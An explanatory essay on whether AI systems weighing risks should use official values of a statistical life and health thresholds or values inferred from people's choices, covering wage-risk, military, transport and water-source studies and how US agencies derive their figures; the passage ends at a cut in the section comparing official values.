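# Official values of life and health or people's observed choices: which should guide AI tradeoffs?

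## The question, and the numbers it concerns

Governments and health systems publish rates at which they will exchange money for a lower risk of death or for better health. An American transport economist assessing whether a guardrail is worth its cost looks up the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. An English committee deciding on a new medicine compares its cost per year of healthy life with a threshold. People make the same exchanges privately when they take a riskier job for higher pay or drive faster to get home sooner, and economists can work out rates from these choices. The published rates often differ from the private ones, and from each other. AI systems now draft regulations, advise individuals and carry out tasks with some independence, and they need a rate because all of this work involves trading money, time and comfort against somebody's health.

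Suppose a state transport department asks an AI system whether to raise the speed limit on its rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. The higher limit will save drivers time but cause more deaths. The size of both effects is fairly well known, because the federal government let states make this change in 1987. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) found that speeds rose by about 2 miles per hour and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent. In the 21 states that raised their limits and had complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

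Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives $20.27 as the US health department's current default value for an hour of unpaid time. At that rate, the hours drivers would save per expected death are worth about $2.5 million, which is the break-even value. An analyst who puts less than that on preventing one expected death should recommend the higher limit, and an analyst who puts more on it should not. The current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, well above the break-even value. An analyst using that figure should reject the higher limit, because drivers would have to save about 700,000 hours per death to justify it.

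The states raised the limit anyway. Ashenfelter and Greenstone reason that a state that did so must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, so it valued a life at no more than $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, the value of the time saved per additional death. An AI that took this choice as its guide to what the state's residents want would recommend 65. The inference is open to question because legislators made the choice, they may have misjudged how many people would die, and the estimate has a sampling error of perhaps a third. But that error is far too small to close the gap with $14.2 million, and the choice came from governments whose voters would use the roads and suffer the crashes. Both rates are defensible, but they lead to opposite recommendations on the speed limit.

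### What the numbers mean

An exchange rate is how much of one good (money, time, comfort) a decision-maker gives up for a unit of another, such as a lower risk of death. An official rate is an exchange rate that a public body adopts for its own decisions.

The best-known official rates concern "statistical lives". When a guardrail goes up, nobody knows whose life it will save, so analysts can only estimate how much it lowers the risk of death across a population. A statistical life is a reduction in risk that adds up to one fewer expected death. For example, a rule that lowers the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people saves one statistical life a year, as does a rule that lowers it by 1 in a million for each of a million people.

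The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The standard arithmetic appears in the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a 2010 briefing for the US Congress. Each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $50, on average, to be rid of it. Between them they would pay

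$50 × 100,000 = $5 million,

and removing the risk from all of them prevents one expected death. The VSL is therefore $5 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk, $50 ÷ 0.00001, gives the same result.

The sums are small for any one person. A VSL of $5 million means $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the transport department's $14.2 million means $14.20. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once proposed quoting the figure in dollars per "micro-risk". According to its *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency worried that the term "value of a statistical life" suggests a price on individual lives.

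A VSL measures how people trade money against small risks of death, and it holds only near the risks they were actually weighing. Someone who would pay $50 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk might hand over everything they own to escape an even chance of death, and there may be no sum for which they would accept certain death. A VSL is therefore not a price at which anyone may kill a named person, or the most that anyone should spend to save one. In 2003 guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the White House budget office told agencies that such figures have "no application to an identifiable individual". HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, warns that the British equivalent, the value of a prevented fatality, is not for emergencies or rescues.

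The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, asks whether the methods that produce the figure are consistent with the disclaimer about what it means. But HM Treasury points out that an appraisal with no value for fatality risk in effect treats safety as worth nothing. In January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a money value on the health gains from reducing fine-particle pollution and ozone, citing uncertainty in the estimates. Lisa Robinson similarly argues, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, that this omission promotes a false sense that the gains are zero.

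A VSL assigns the same value to preventing a death at 85 as to preventing one at 25. To count years instead, analysts use the value of a statistical life year (VSLY), which is a VSL divided by the expected years of life remaining, usually with later years discounted. A VSL of $5 million spread evenly over forty years gives $125,000 a year. Discounting reduces the divisor, which raises the value of each year. The US health department starts from a VSL of $14.1 million, discounts at 3 percent and gets a VSLY of $611,000. A measure that mainly protects old people tends to look better when analysts count lives than when they count life years.

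Neither unit accounts for the quality of the years. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) weights each year of life by health, from 1 for full health to 0 for a state as bad as death, with negative weights for worse states. In an example from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025), two people who each gain a year at 50 percent quality gain one QALY between them.

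Health systems mostly use QALYs with a cost-per-QALY threshold, the most they will normally pay for one more. NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service in England, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000, and goes up to £300,000 for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. England's health department uses £70,000 per QALY, in 2020/21 prices, when it appraises policy. The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that the department used this figure in November 2024 to value the health gains from raising the legal age for buying tobacco. A programme that cost £50,000 per QALY would fail by NICE's standard threshold but pass by the department's value. The health service uses the threshold to decide what to buy, while ministers use the department's value to help compare policies, but an AI told only to use the official rate would still have to choose between them.

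### Official values and observed choices overlap

Economists have two main ways to find out what people would give up for safety. A revealed preference is a valuation inferred from what people choose when they bear the consequences, for example from the extra pay workers get in dangerous jobs or from what buyers spend on smoke detectors and optional car safety features. A stated preference is a valuation inferred from answers to survey questions or hypothetical choices. HM Treasury says revealed preference is more reliable because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and it tells officials to use surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is missing.

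In the United States, officials mostly derive their values of life and health from people's choices, although asking whether AI should follow official values or observed choices suggests otherwise. EPA's long-standing central figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from 26 studies, of which 21 inferred the value of risk from wages and five were surveys. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) likewise begins from private decisions about jobs and purchases. In the speed-limit case, then, the official value and the observed choices are both based on behaviour.

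Officials average and edit the estimates that studies produce. EPA applies one central figure to everybody, whatever their age or income, although the people in the studies differed in both. From 2004, EPA's air office used a lower value drawn from newer literature reviews, but the agency later returned to its older value because the newer one had not been through the same scientific review. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the VSL for children at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from a handful of surveys and that other agencies did not value children and adults differently. Opponents had been able to fight the doubling because the Commission published its draft and took comments, which nobody does with an estimate that an AI system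 forms during a task.

So the choice is usually between two estimates based on behaviour. The official value is averaged, edited and published, and describes a large number of people in other circumstances. An estimate taken directly from the choices of the people at hand may fit them better, but it rests on far less evidence and has had no outside review. Britain is a partial exception, because the Regulatory Policy Committee describes all the UK measures, including the QALY value and the value of a prevented fatality, as averages of survey answers rather than estimates from observed choices.

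### Three roles for an AI

An AI system can face this question when it prepares an analysis for a public body. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini model, going from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. In August the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a general policy on its staff's use of AI. Federal agencies must compare costs and benefits for any rule with an expected economic impact of $100 million a year or more, so a system that drafts such rules will sooner or later handle a VSL. The Congressional Research Service looked at more than 20 rules from 2007 to 2009 and found that, for some of them, the size of the VSL affected whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

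An AI can also act for one person. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to order her a car, and a $600 safety package would lower her risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 over the years she owns it. The break-even value is $6 million. At the transport department's rate, the package is worth $1,420 to her, so the assistant should add it. But if she turned down equally good protection at $400 when she bought her last car, her choice implies a VSL below $4 million, and the assistant should leave the package off. Most users will have given no instruction about this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that a person who delegates a decision cannot specify every tradeoff in advance, and reports that models fill the gap with a default attitude to risk. These defaults vary. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) found that six models put very different prices on a user's waiting, walking,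 hunger and pain, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's deployment context reshapes its preferences and values.

Other operations put third parties at risk. An AI that schedules delivery vans can save minutes by sending them down a residential street when children are walking to school. The company and its customers benefit from the faster delivery, but the children bear the risk. The AI may have plenty of data on what customers will pay for speed, but that data doesn't cover what risk the families on the street would accept. The roles can overlap, since a navigation assistant that works for one driver also affects every pedestrian on the route.

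### Three broad answers

One answer is that AI systems should defer to the official body, using its number instead of their own estimate even when the two differ. The system advising on the speed limit would use $14.2 million and recommend against the change, regardless of what the states did after 1987. The shopping assistant would add the safety package unless its user said otherwise.

Another approach is for the AI to use an official rate when it knows little about the people concerned, but to follow their own choices once it has good evidence of them. The car buyer would then go without the package, and the speed limit would go up if the AI accepts a legislature's decision as evidence of what residents want.

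An AI could also choose a rate based on whom it is working for, who bears the risk, and how large the risk is. The same system might apply the department's figure when it drafts a rule for the department, follow the car buyer's past choices when it shops for her, and refuse to use a delivery company's preference for speed to set the rate for risks to children on the street.

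## How a value of life is read from behaviour, and why the readings disagree

The US transport department's $14.2 million and Ashenfelter and Greenstone's $1.54 million both come from behaviour, yet the first is more than four times the second even after adjusting for inflation. Part of the difficulty is that economists observe only choices, such as a worker taking one job over another or a traveller boarding one boat over another, and need a theory to turn those choices into a value of a statistical life (VSL), measured in dollars per death. The usual theory is expected utility, in which a person judges a risky option by how good each outcome would be, weighted by its probability.

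### The formula

Take a person with wealth w who has a probability p of dying this year. Let u_alive(w) be the value of having that wealth and surviving, and u_dead(w) the value the person now places on leaving it behind at death. Expected utility is

(1 − p) × u_alive(w) + p × u_dead(w).

Suppose the risk rises by a small amount, dp. Expected utility falls by dp times the gap between living and dying, u_alive(w) − u_dead(w). An extra sum of money, dw, raises it again by dw times the expected value of one more dollar. That dollar is worth u′_alive(w) to a survivor and u′_dead(w) as a bequest, where the prime means "per extra dollar". The VSL is the amount of money per unit of risk that makes the gain cancel the loss:

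VSL = dw/dp = [u_alive(w) − u_dead(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′_alive(w) + p × u′_dead(w)].

The top line measures how much better it is to live than to die, and the bottom line converts that into dollars.

Wealth normally raises the VSL because a richer person misses each dollar less and has more to lose by dying, since money is worth more to someone alive than as a bequest. A higher baseline risk also raises the VSL, because money matters less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. If the value of being alive is the square root of wealth, and the person cares nothing for bequests, the formula reduces to 2w/(1 − p). Someone with $2 million of lifetime wealth and a negligible risk of death then has a VSL of $4 million. Doubling the wealth doubles the VSL, as does raising the risk of death to one half. Raising the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 24 in 1,000 adds only about 2 percent.

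The formula therefore gives no reason to expect everyone to have the same VSL. It also assumes that people know the risk and weigh it correctly, which real workers and travellers may not do.

### Wages and the risk of death

Most American estimates come from the labour market. Adam Smith observed that employers must pay people more to take risky jobs, and in the 1970s the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen turned the observation into a method for valuing safety. A researcher collects the pay of a large number of workers and attaches to each the death rate for their occupation or industry. The researcher then fits an equation of the form

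annual pay = a + b × risk of death + c × other traits + error,

where the other traits include schooling, experience, region and whatever else the data record about the worker and the job. The coefficient b is the extra pay that goes with extra risk among workers who are otherwise alike on paper.

Suppose b means that jobs with an extra yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 pay $1,000 more a year. The VSL is then $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million. Many studies use the logarithm of pay, so b gives the premium as a percentage. At average pay of $50,000, a 2 percent premium is the same $1,000.

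Over a 2,000-hour working year, that premium is 50 cents an hour. The researcher has to separate this premium from the other reasons one person earns more than another. In raw data, dangerous jobs can easily pay less than safe ones, because they often go to people with little schooling. Whether the premium exists is still disputed. A post on a statistics blog, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), objects to press coverage that treats it as established.

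*The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) explains why even a correct b has a limited meaning. If an anxious worker takes a safe job, a typical worker a middling one and a daring worker a dangerous one, a line through their pay and risk shows what each accepted for the job they took. It doesn't show what the anxious worker would want for the daring worker's job, which could be far more than the daring worker accepted. The slope b is an average over an unknown mix of people, each at a different level of risk.

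Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, put the average VSL from US labour-market studies at $12.0 million in 2022 dollars, after correcting for publication bias. They also report a study in which the VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62, much as earnings do over a working life.

### Soldiers, travellers and households fetching water

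The US Army offers a different test because both the pay and the danger of its jobs change. Greenberg and colleagues studied whether about 430,000 soldiers reenlisted when their first terms ended between 2002 and 2010. The Army offered cash bonuses that varied by occupation and changed without warning, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised death rates much faster in some occupations than in others. For infantrymen, the death rate over a four-year term rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007.

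The researchers modelled the choice to stay or leave as depending on the bonus, the recent death rate in the soldier's occupation, and many other traits. An extra $1,000 raised the chance of reenlisting by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by about 0.26 points. Roughly $565 more would therefore offset an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of about $565,000. Across their specifications, the average VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000 in 2019 dollars, less than a tenth of the usual civilian figure.

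León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied a choice that almost everyone flying to or from Sierra Leone had to make. The international airport is across an estuary from the capital, Freetown, and passengers had up to four ways to cross. The ferry cost $2 and took about 100 minutes, including the bus ride at the far end. The water taxi cost $40 and took about 45 minutes. There was also a hovercraft and an ageing Soviet-era helicopter, which was the fastest and most expensive option. The death rates estimated from past accidents, per 100,000 passenger-trips, were 4.43 for the ferry, 2.55 for the water taxi, 3.88 for the hovercraft and 18.41 for the helicopter.

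A traveller who values an hour at $30 saves $27.50 worth of time by taking the water taxi instead of the ferry, which leaves an extra cost of $10.50. The risk of death falls by 1.88 in 100,000, so the break-even value of a statistical life (VSL) is about $560,000. If the traveller values an hour at only $20, the break-even VSL is over $1 million. León and Miguel applied this reasoning statistically to 1,793 trips by 561 travellers, using their wages to value their time. They estimated an average VSL of $577,000 for Africans and $924,000 for others. The Africans in the sample earned an average of about $62,000 a year after adjustment for local prices, so they were far from typical of the continent.

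In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues (2011) measured how much families in rural western Kenya valued cleaner water, using walking time instead of money. A charity encased springs in concrete to keep out contamination, and the researchers chose at random which springs it would protect first. Diarrhoea fell by about a quarter among young children in households that used the protected springs. Families could often choose between a protected spring and a nearer unprotected source. From those choices, the researchers estimated that an average household valued a year's access to a protected spring at 32.4 days of work.

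Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of diarrhoea per household per year, so households gave up about 10 working days per case prevented. If deaths fall in proportion to cases, preventing one child's death means preventing roughly 860 cases, which corresponds to 8,742 working days of walking. Kremer and colleagues used households' answers about trading time for money to value a day of water-collecting time at under 9 cents, which gives $769 per child's death prevented. They treat this figure as an upper bound because families may also have liked the clearer water and easier collection.

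Ashenfelter and Greenstone also converted time into money at the average hourly wage, about $12 in 1997. They then tried to turn their upper bound into an estimate by comparing states that raised their speed limits with those that didn't. Most of the results were below $1.54 million but too imprecise to show how far below.

Other American evidence is closer to the official figures. Rohlfs (2012), in *Economic Cost of Conscription*, used young men's responses to the Vietnam draft to estimate that the VSL was at most $7 million to $12 million. Kniesner and Viscusi report estimates of $3.8 million to $17.2 million from seat-belt use, depending on assumptions about the time and discomfort of buckling up. Motorcyclists' use of helmets implied a VSL of $2.9 million.

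| Setting and source | What people gave up or gained | Method | VSL | Price basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs (Kniesner and Viscusi) | Extra pay | Average of wage-risk studies, corrected for selective publication | $12.0 million | 2022 dollars |
| US seat belts (Kniesner and Viscusi) | Time and comfort | Use of belts, with assumed costs | $3.8–17.2 million | 2022 dollars |
| Vietnam draft (Rohlfs) | College costs, or the freedom to stay a civilian | Enrolment and enlistment under the draft | At most $7–12 million | 2009 dollars |
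| US rural interstates (Ashenfelter and Greenstone) | Driving time | States' adoption of a higher limit | At most $1.54 million | 1997 dollars |
| US Army (Greenberg and colleagues) | Reenlistment bonus | Model of staying or leaving | $0.5–0.9 million | 2019 dollars |
| Sierra Leone airport (León and Miguel) | Fare and travel time | Model of transport choice | $577,000 (Africans), $924,000 (others) | Dollars adjusted for local prices, 2012 survey |
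| Rural Kenya (Kremer and colleagues) | Walking time | Choice of water source, with random protection of springs | At most $769 per child's death | US dollars, 2007 survey |

Converting the estimates to the same year's dollars removes little of the spread between them. In 2022 dollars, the speed-limit bound is about $2.8 million and the top of the Army range is about $1 million.

### Why the estimates differ

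Some of the disagreement comes from features of a job or journey that the researcher can't see. Deadlier jobs also tend to cause more injuries, so a pay premium for danger usually covers both. In the Army data, death and injury rates were so closely correlated (0.93) that Greenberg and colleagues could not separate their effects. In the wage example, if $200 of the $1,000 premium compensates for injuries and dirt, the VSL is $8 million instead of $10 million.

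The error can go in either direction. León and Miguel asked travellers to rate the noise, crowding, seats and clientele of each way across the estuary. Adjusting for these ratings nearly doubled their $295,000 estimate for African travellers and slightly lowered the estimate for other travellers. In *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, a paper on road safety, Ashenfelter and Greenstone conclude that omitted variables and selective publication produce "severely biased estimates", and they suspect the same of other fields.

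Even so, hidden job traits probably don't explain why American workers appear to value their lives at ten times what soldiers do. Jonathan Lee and Laura Taylor used federal safety inspections, which the government assigned at random, to separate changes in risk from other features of the job. Greenberg and colleagues report Lee and Taylor's estimate as $8.5 million to $10.6 million in 2019 dollars, close to the $10 million median of the ordinary wage studies.

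Mistaken beliefs are harder to rule out. If workers take $1,000 for a risk they believe to be 1 in 20,000, their VSL is $20 million. An analyst who divides by the true risk of 1 in 10,000 will report $10 million. In Sierra Leone, 63 percent of travellers correctly named the helicopter as the most dangerous option. But 60 percent thought the ferry was the safest, and only 7 percent knew it was the water taxi. Among those who took the ferry, 84 percent gave safety as a reason. The model treats their choice as accepting extra risk to save money, though many thought the ferry was the safest crossing as well as the cheapest.

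Kenyan parents had even less evidence to judge by. After the charity protected the spring, a child who would have had five bouts of diarrhoea in a year might have four. That change is hard to notice, and its link to a rare death is even harder to see. Knowing more about how to prevent diarrhoea made no significant difference to how far people would walk. If a household sees no connection between the spring and its child's survival, its choice not to walk further doesn't show how much it values that survival.

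Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, add that people judge tiny risks badly, and that inattention or weak self-control can keep them from acting on what they value, as when someone who thinks life is priceless leaves a seat belt undone. They avoided probabilities by asking Americans to choose between pairs of completed life stories that differed in income, age at death and other respects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, and its implied value for a longer life was within 50 percent of the human one. This method avoids misjudged risk, but it brings back a problem with stated preferences, which is that nobody has to live with the answer. In Kenya, the value of a protected spring was nearly twice as high when inferred from households' survey rankings of their water sources as when inferred from their walks to those sources.

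People also differ in how much they mind danger, and they choose their work accordingly. Greenberg and colleagues estimated an average VSL of $449,000 for men in combat occupations and $670,000 for men in other occupations, a modest gap with wide and overlapping margins of error. But the combat soldiers faced nearly three times the risk. When the researchers estimated how each group's VSL changed with risk and compared the groups at the same four-year death rate of 8 per 1,000, the figures were $374,000 and $2.8 million. This sevenfold difference did not appear in the averages because the men who minded danger least had taken the most dangerous jobs.

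The same estimates fit the expected-utility formula poorly. Among men in combat occupations, the VSL rises from $180,000 at a death rate of 1 per 1,000 to $2.02 million at 24 per 1,000. Under the formula, the extra risk alone should raise it by about 2 percent. Larger bonuses also make soldiers richer, but the sums are too small to make much difference, since $12,900 would compensate an infantryman for the whole rise in deaths between 2002 and 2007. Greenberg and colleagues also constrained their curves so that the VSL never fell as risk rose, which means the direction of the change was partly an assumption. The increase may be so large because soldiers pay little attention to the risk of death until it becomes conspicuous. In that case, the low VSLs at low risk partly reflect inattention.

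Income produces the widest differences. Broughel (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, cites country estimates that range from about $100,000 in Ethiopia to more than $16 million in Norway. Economists measure the effect with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. Its size is unsettled. León and Miguel report estimates in the literature between 0.4 and 1.7. Their own estimate was 1.77 in the abstract of *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (2013), an earlier version of their study, but less than one in the 2016 version. The choice of elasticity matters a great deal when incomes are far apart. For someone with a hundredth of an American's income, an elasticity of one reduces an American VSL of $12 million to $120,000, while an elasticity of two reduces it to $1,200.

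The Kenyan result looks less strange in hours than in dollars. Households there would give up at most 8,742 eight-hour days, or about 70,000 hours, to prevent one child's death. The American states that raised their speed limits accepted each additional death in exchange for at most 125,000 hours of saved driving time. The two bounds differ by a factor of 2,000 in money but by less than two in time. The comparison is loose, since one bound concerns small children and the other road users, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the price of an hour, which was about 1 cent in the Kenyan study and $12 in the American one.

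The dollar value placed on time is doubtful. The Kenyan figure is 7 percent of the local farm wage. Kremer and colleagues also tried 25 percent, which raises the value of preventing a death to $2,715, and the full wage would raise it to about $11,000. A household with almost no cash will give up a lot of time to save a little money, so a low dollar value may reflect a shortage of money more than a lack of concern for the child. The same may apply to young soldiers. Most received the bonus as a single payment on signing, and someone short of cash may accept a risk for $10,000 today that they would refuse if they could borrow.

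Soldiers' youth and modest pay explain some of the gap between their VSL and that of civilians, but not most of it. The average soldier in the study was 24 and earned about $30,000 a year. The civilian VSL at 18 is half the civilian average, but still more than six times the Army figure. Much of the rest may be due to sorting by risk tolerance, since everyone in the study had already volunteered for the Army once, in most cases during or shortly before a war.

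Lastly, the studies don't all measure the same trade. Soldiers and workers accept money to bear a risk themselves, parents walk further to protect a child, and legislators set speed limits for other people. Economists often assume that a person would accept about as much money to bear a small risk as they would pay to avoid it, but the two amounts can differ. Some choices are also less informative than others. Whether a motorcyclist wears a helmet shows only that the VSL is above or below some value, not by how much.

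### Real differences and errors

Before replacing an average with a more specific number, an analyst needs to know which of these causes produced the difference between the two. If combat soldiers really mind risk less than truck drivers, an average misdescribes both groups. If the difference comes from a noisy estimate or a mistaken belief, the average may be the better guide, even for a person whose choices seem to contradict it.

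The Army's body armour shows what is at stake. From 2005 the Army issued improved armour that cost $760 a set and cut deaths by an estimated 15 percent. Greenberg and colleagues calculated what it was worth to two groups of men in that year. Truck drivers faced a death rate of 7.8 per 1,000 and had a VSL of about $2.73 million, so the armour was worth

0.0078 × 0.15 × $2,730,000 ≈ $3,194

to each of them. Infantrymen faced a higher death rate, 11.3 per 1,000, but their VSL was only $428,000, which made the armour worth $725, just under its cost. On these numbers, the researchers conclude, the Army would have done best by giving the armour to the truck drivers and paying the infantry larger bonuses. With a civilian VSL of $10 million, the armour would have been worth almost $17,000 to each infantryman.

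This is unusually good evidence of a real difference, because the men had the same employer, the comparison holds the level of risk constant, and the Army and the press published the deaths. The estimates also changed little when the researchers tried 18 other ways of measuring the risk that soldiers might have expected. Still, a more flexible version of the model implied that about a tenth of soldiers were more likely to reenlist as deaths rose. Few of them can have wanted to die, but some probably wanted to see combat, and some of the pattern is likely to be statistical noise. These two factors may also explain part of the infantry's low VSL. The estimates can't show whether even real indifference to danger would justify sending men out with worse armour, which is a moral question.

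Elsewhere the case is weaker. The gap between African and other travellers in Sierra Leone shrinks by about a third once León and Miguel allow for earnings, expected lifespan and how strongly people believe that fate controls their lives, and in some versions of the analysis it isn't statistically significant. They found similar results for Sierra Leoneans and other Africans, and when they left out people's first trips through the airport, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the risks doesn't explain the gap. In Kenya, nobody can say how much of the $769 reflects poverty and how much reflects parents' uncertainty about what the spring did for their children.

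Broughel points out that the usual reason for using a VSL is that it reflects people's own preferences, and that a population average no longer does this. People who would pay less than the average for safety can be worse off if they have to pay for a rule based on that average. Kniesner and Viscusi still favour one VSL for all ages in most settings, although they accept that the underlying values vary.

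For a single person, statistics offers a way to decide how far to move from the average. The weight on the person's own estimate should be

variance of true VSLs ÷ (variance of true VSLs + variance of the error),

where the first variance describes how much people really differ and the second how unreliable the individual estimate is. Consider the woman whose AI assistant must decide on a $600 car safety package with a break-even value of $6 million. Suppose that VSLs among buyers like her average $12 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and that her past purchases point to $3 million. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of $8 million, her own figure gets a weight of 0.2. The best estimate of her VSL is then $10.2 million, and the assistant should add the package. If the standard deviation of the error is only $2 million, the weight is 0.8 and the best estimate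 is $4.8 million, so the assistant should leave it off.

More data will reduce that kind of error, but they won't correct a mistaken belief she brings to every purchase. Her refusal to pay $400 for safety equipment on her last car implied a VSL below $4 million only if she knew the equipment would cut her risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. If she thought the reduction was 1 in 50,000, the refusal shows only that her VSL is below $20 million, which is consistent with the average. Ten more refusals based on the same belief would look like strong evidence of a low VSL but would add almost nothing. Telling her the true figure and offering the equipment again would show whether she values safety less than most people do.

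## How agencies turn estimates into an official value of life

An agency writing a national safety rule can't find out what each person believes about the risk or would pay to avoid it, so it derives one VSL for everyone from published economic studies, mostly of the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Some steps are measurements, such as how much prices have risen since the studies came out, but others are judgements that other officials could reasonably have made differently, and some of those change the result by millions of dollars.

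### From $9.0 million to $14.1 million

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes enough detail to trace how it reaches its figure. Kearsley's 2026 update starts from a literature review that HHS commissioned from Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt. They set criteria for selecting studies and arrived at values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. HHS uses the ends of that range as its low and high estimates and the midpoint, $9.0 million, as its central estimate.

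The choice of criteria is a judgement, because stricter or looser criteria would include different studies. Using the midpoint of the range is also a judgement, because if most of the suitable estimates were near the bottom, their average would be well below $9.0 million.

HHS then brings the figure up to 2025. Federal statistics show how much consumer prices and workers' real earnings have risen since 2013, and the two adjustments together add about 55 percent:

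$9.0 million × 1.55 ≈ $14.0 million.

Agencies can measure prices and earnings, but they have to judge how much higher earnings should raise the VSL. HHS assumes an income elasticity of 1.0, while EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) list elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0 for the same kind of adjustment.

For later years, HHS uses the Congressional Budget Office's forecast that real earnings will grow by 1.117 percent a year, which gives a VSL of $14.1 million for 2026 and $15.6 million for 2035. With an elasticity of 0.4, the 2035 figure would be about $14.6 million.

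The same steps turn the low and high estimates into $6.6 million and $21.5 million for 2026. Some decisions are the same across that range. The break-even value was about $2.5 million for the rural speed limit and $6 million for the car buyer's safety package, so an analyst using any of the three HHS figures would keep the lower limit and buy the package. But a rule that costs $10 million per death prevented is justified at the central value and not at the low one.

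To get its value of a statistical life year (VSLY), HHS takes a person aged 40, the average age in the studies, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounting those years at 3 percent reduces them to the equivalent of 23.1 years today. Dividing gives

$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000 per year.

HHS repeats the calculation with a discount rate of 7 percent, which reduces the discounted remaining years to 13.7 and raises the VSLY to about $1.03 million. The VSLY rises because HHS holds the VSL fixed at $14.1 million and divides it by fewer discounted years, even though a higher discount rate normally makes future benefits look smaller.

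The choice of discount rate makes no difference for the 40-year-old, whose remaining years add up to $14.1 million either way, but it matters for everyone else. Ten more years of life count as 8.5 discounted years at 3 percent and 7.0 at 7 percent. Preventing the death of an old person with ten years left is therefore worth about $5.2 million at the lower rate and $7.2 million at the higher one, an increase of almost 40 percent.

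This calculation uses measured life tables, but it also relies on judgements: the discount rates, the choice of a 40-year-old, and the assumption that every year of life has the same value before discounting.

### Studies that never reach the reviewer

A review of published VSL estimates can overstate the true value because researchers don't publish everything they find. Suppose the true VSL is $8 million, and a small study estimates it with a standard error of $8 million. By the usual test, the estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds about $15.7 million. If researchers abandon insignificant results, or journals reject them, the small studies that are published will have estimates nearly double the true value or higher. Large, precise studies can pass the same test with estimates close to $8 million.

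Economists use this pattern to correct the average. They collect the published estimates and fit a line,

estimate = a + b × standard error.

Without selective publication, estimates from imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the same value as those from precise ones, so *b* should be close to zero. If *b* is positive, the imprecise studies' estimates are too high, and the corrected VSL is *a*, the value the line predicts for a study with no error.

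Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, applied a fuller version of this method to 68 labour-market studies, once using all 1,025 estimates and once using only the best estimate from each study. Before correction, the average was $12.0 million for the full set and $12.2 million for the best estimates, in 2015 dollars. After correction, the figures fell to $8.1 million and $3.5 million, respectively.

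Viscusi argues that choosing a best estimate adds a second round of selection. An author may prefer a figure in line with earlier studies, partly because the people who wrote those studies may review the paper. This would explain why an earlier analysis by Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles, which used only best estimates, produced a corrected VSL of just $1.1 million.

Viscusi concludes that agencies were right to rely on the literature, because $8.1 million was close to the values they were using at the time. That conclusion depends on trusting the full set of estimates. Viscusi accepts that authors can have good statistical reasons for preferring one estimate, and an agency that gave those reasons more weight would get a figure less than half as large. The values also depend on the choice of data. Among estimates that used the more recent federal census of fatal work injuries, the corrected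 values were $11.4 million for the full set and $4.4 million for the best estimates.

The correction also cannot remove an error that all the studies share, such as a general tendency among workers to underestimate how dangerous their jobs are.

As of 2018, Viscusi knew of no government agency that had adopted such a correction. Agencies have instead dealt with the uncertainty in the literature by choosing which studies to include and how to average them, and their choices have differed from one agency to another.

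### The official values compared

EPA relies on the oldest evidence, 26 studies that date from 1974 to 1991. Viscusi was an author of five of them. In 2022 dollars, the studies' estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. EPA fits a skewed bell curve to them and uses the curve's mean, $10.7 million. The median of the 26 estimates is about $8.6 million, lower than the mean because a few very high estimates pull the mean up. EPA concedes that the studies may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income", and it has been considering newer ones for years. It keeps the old value because its science advisers reviewed and endorsed it.

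The U.S. Department of Transportation started over with newer evidence. Its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* set the value at $9.1 million for 2012 and used an income elasticity of 1.0, as HHS did.

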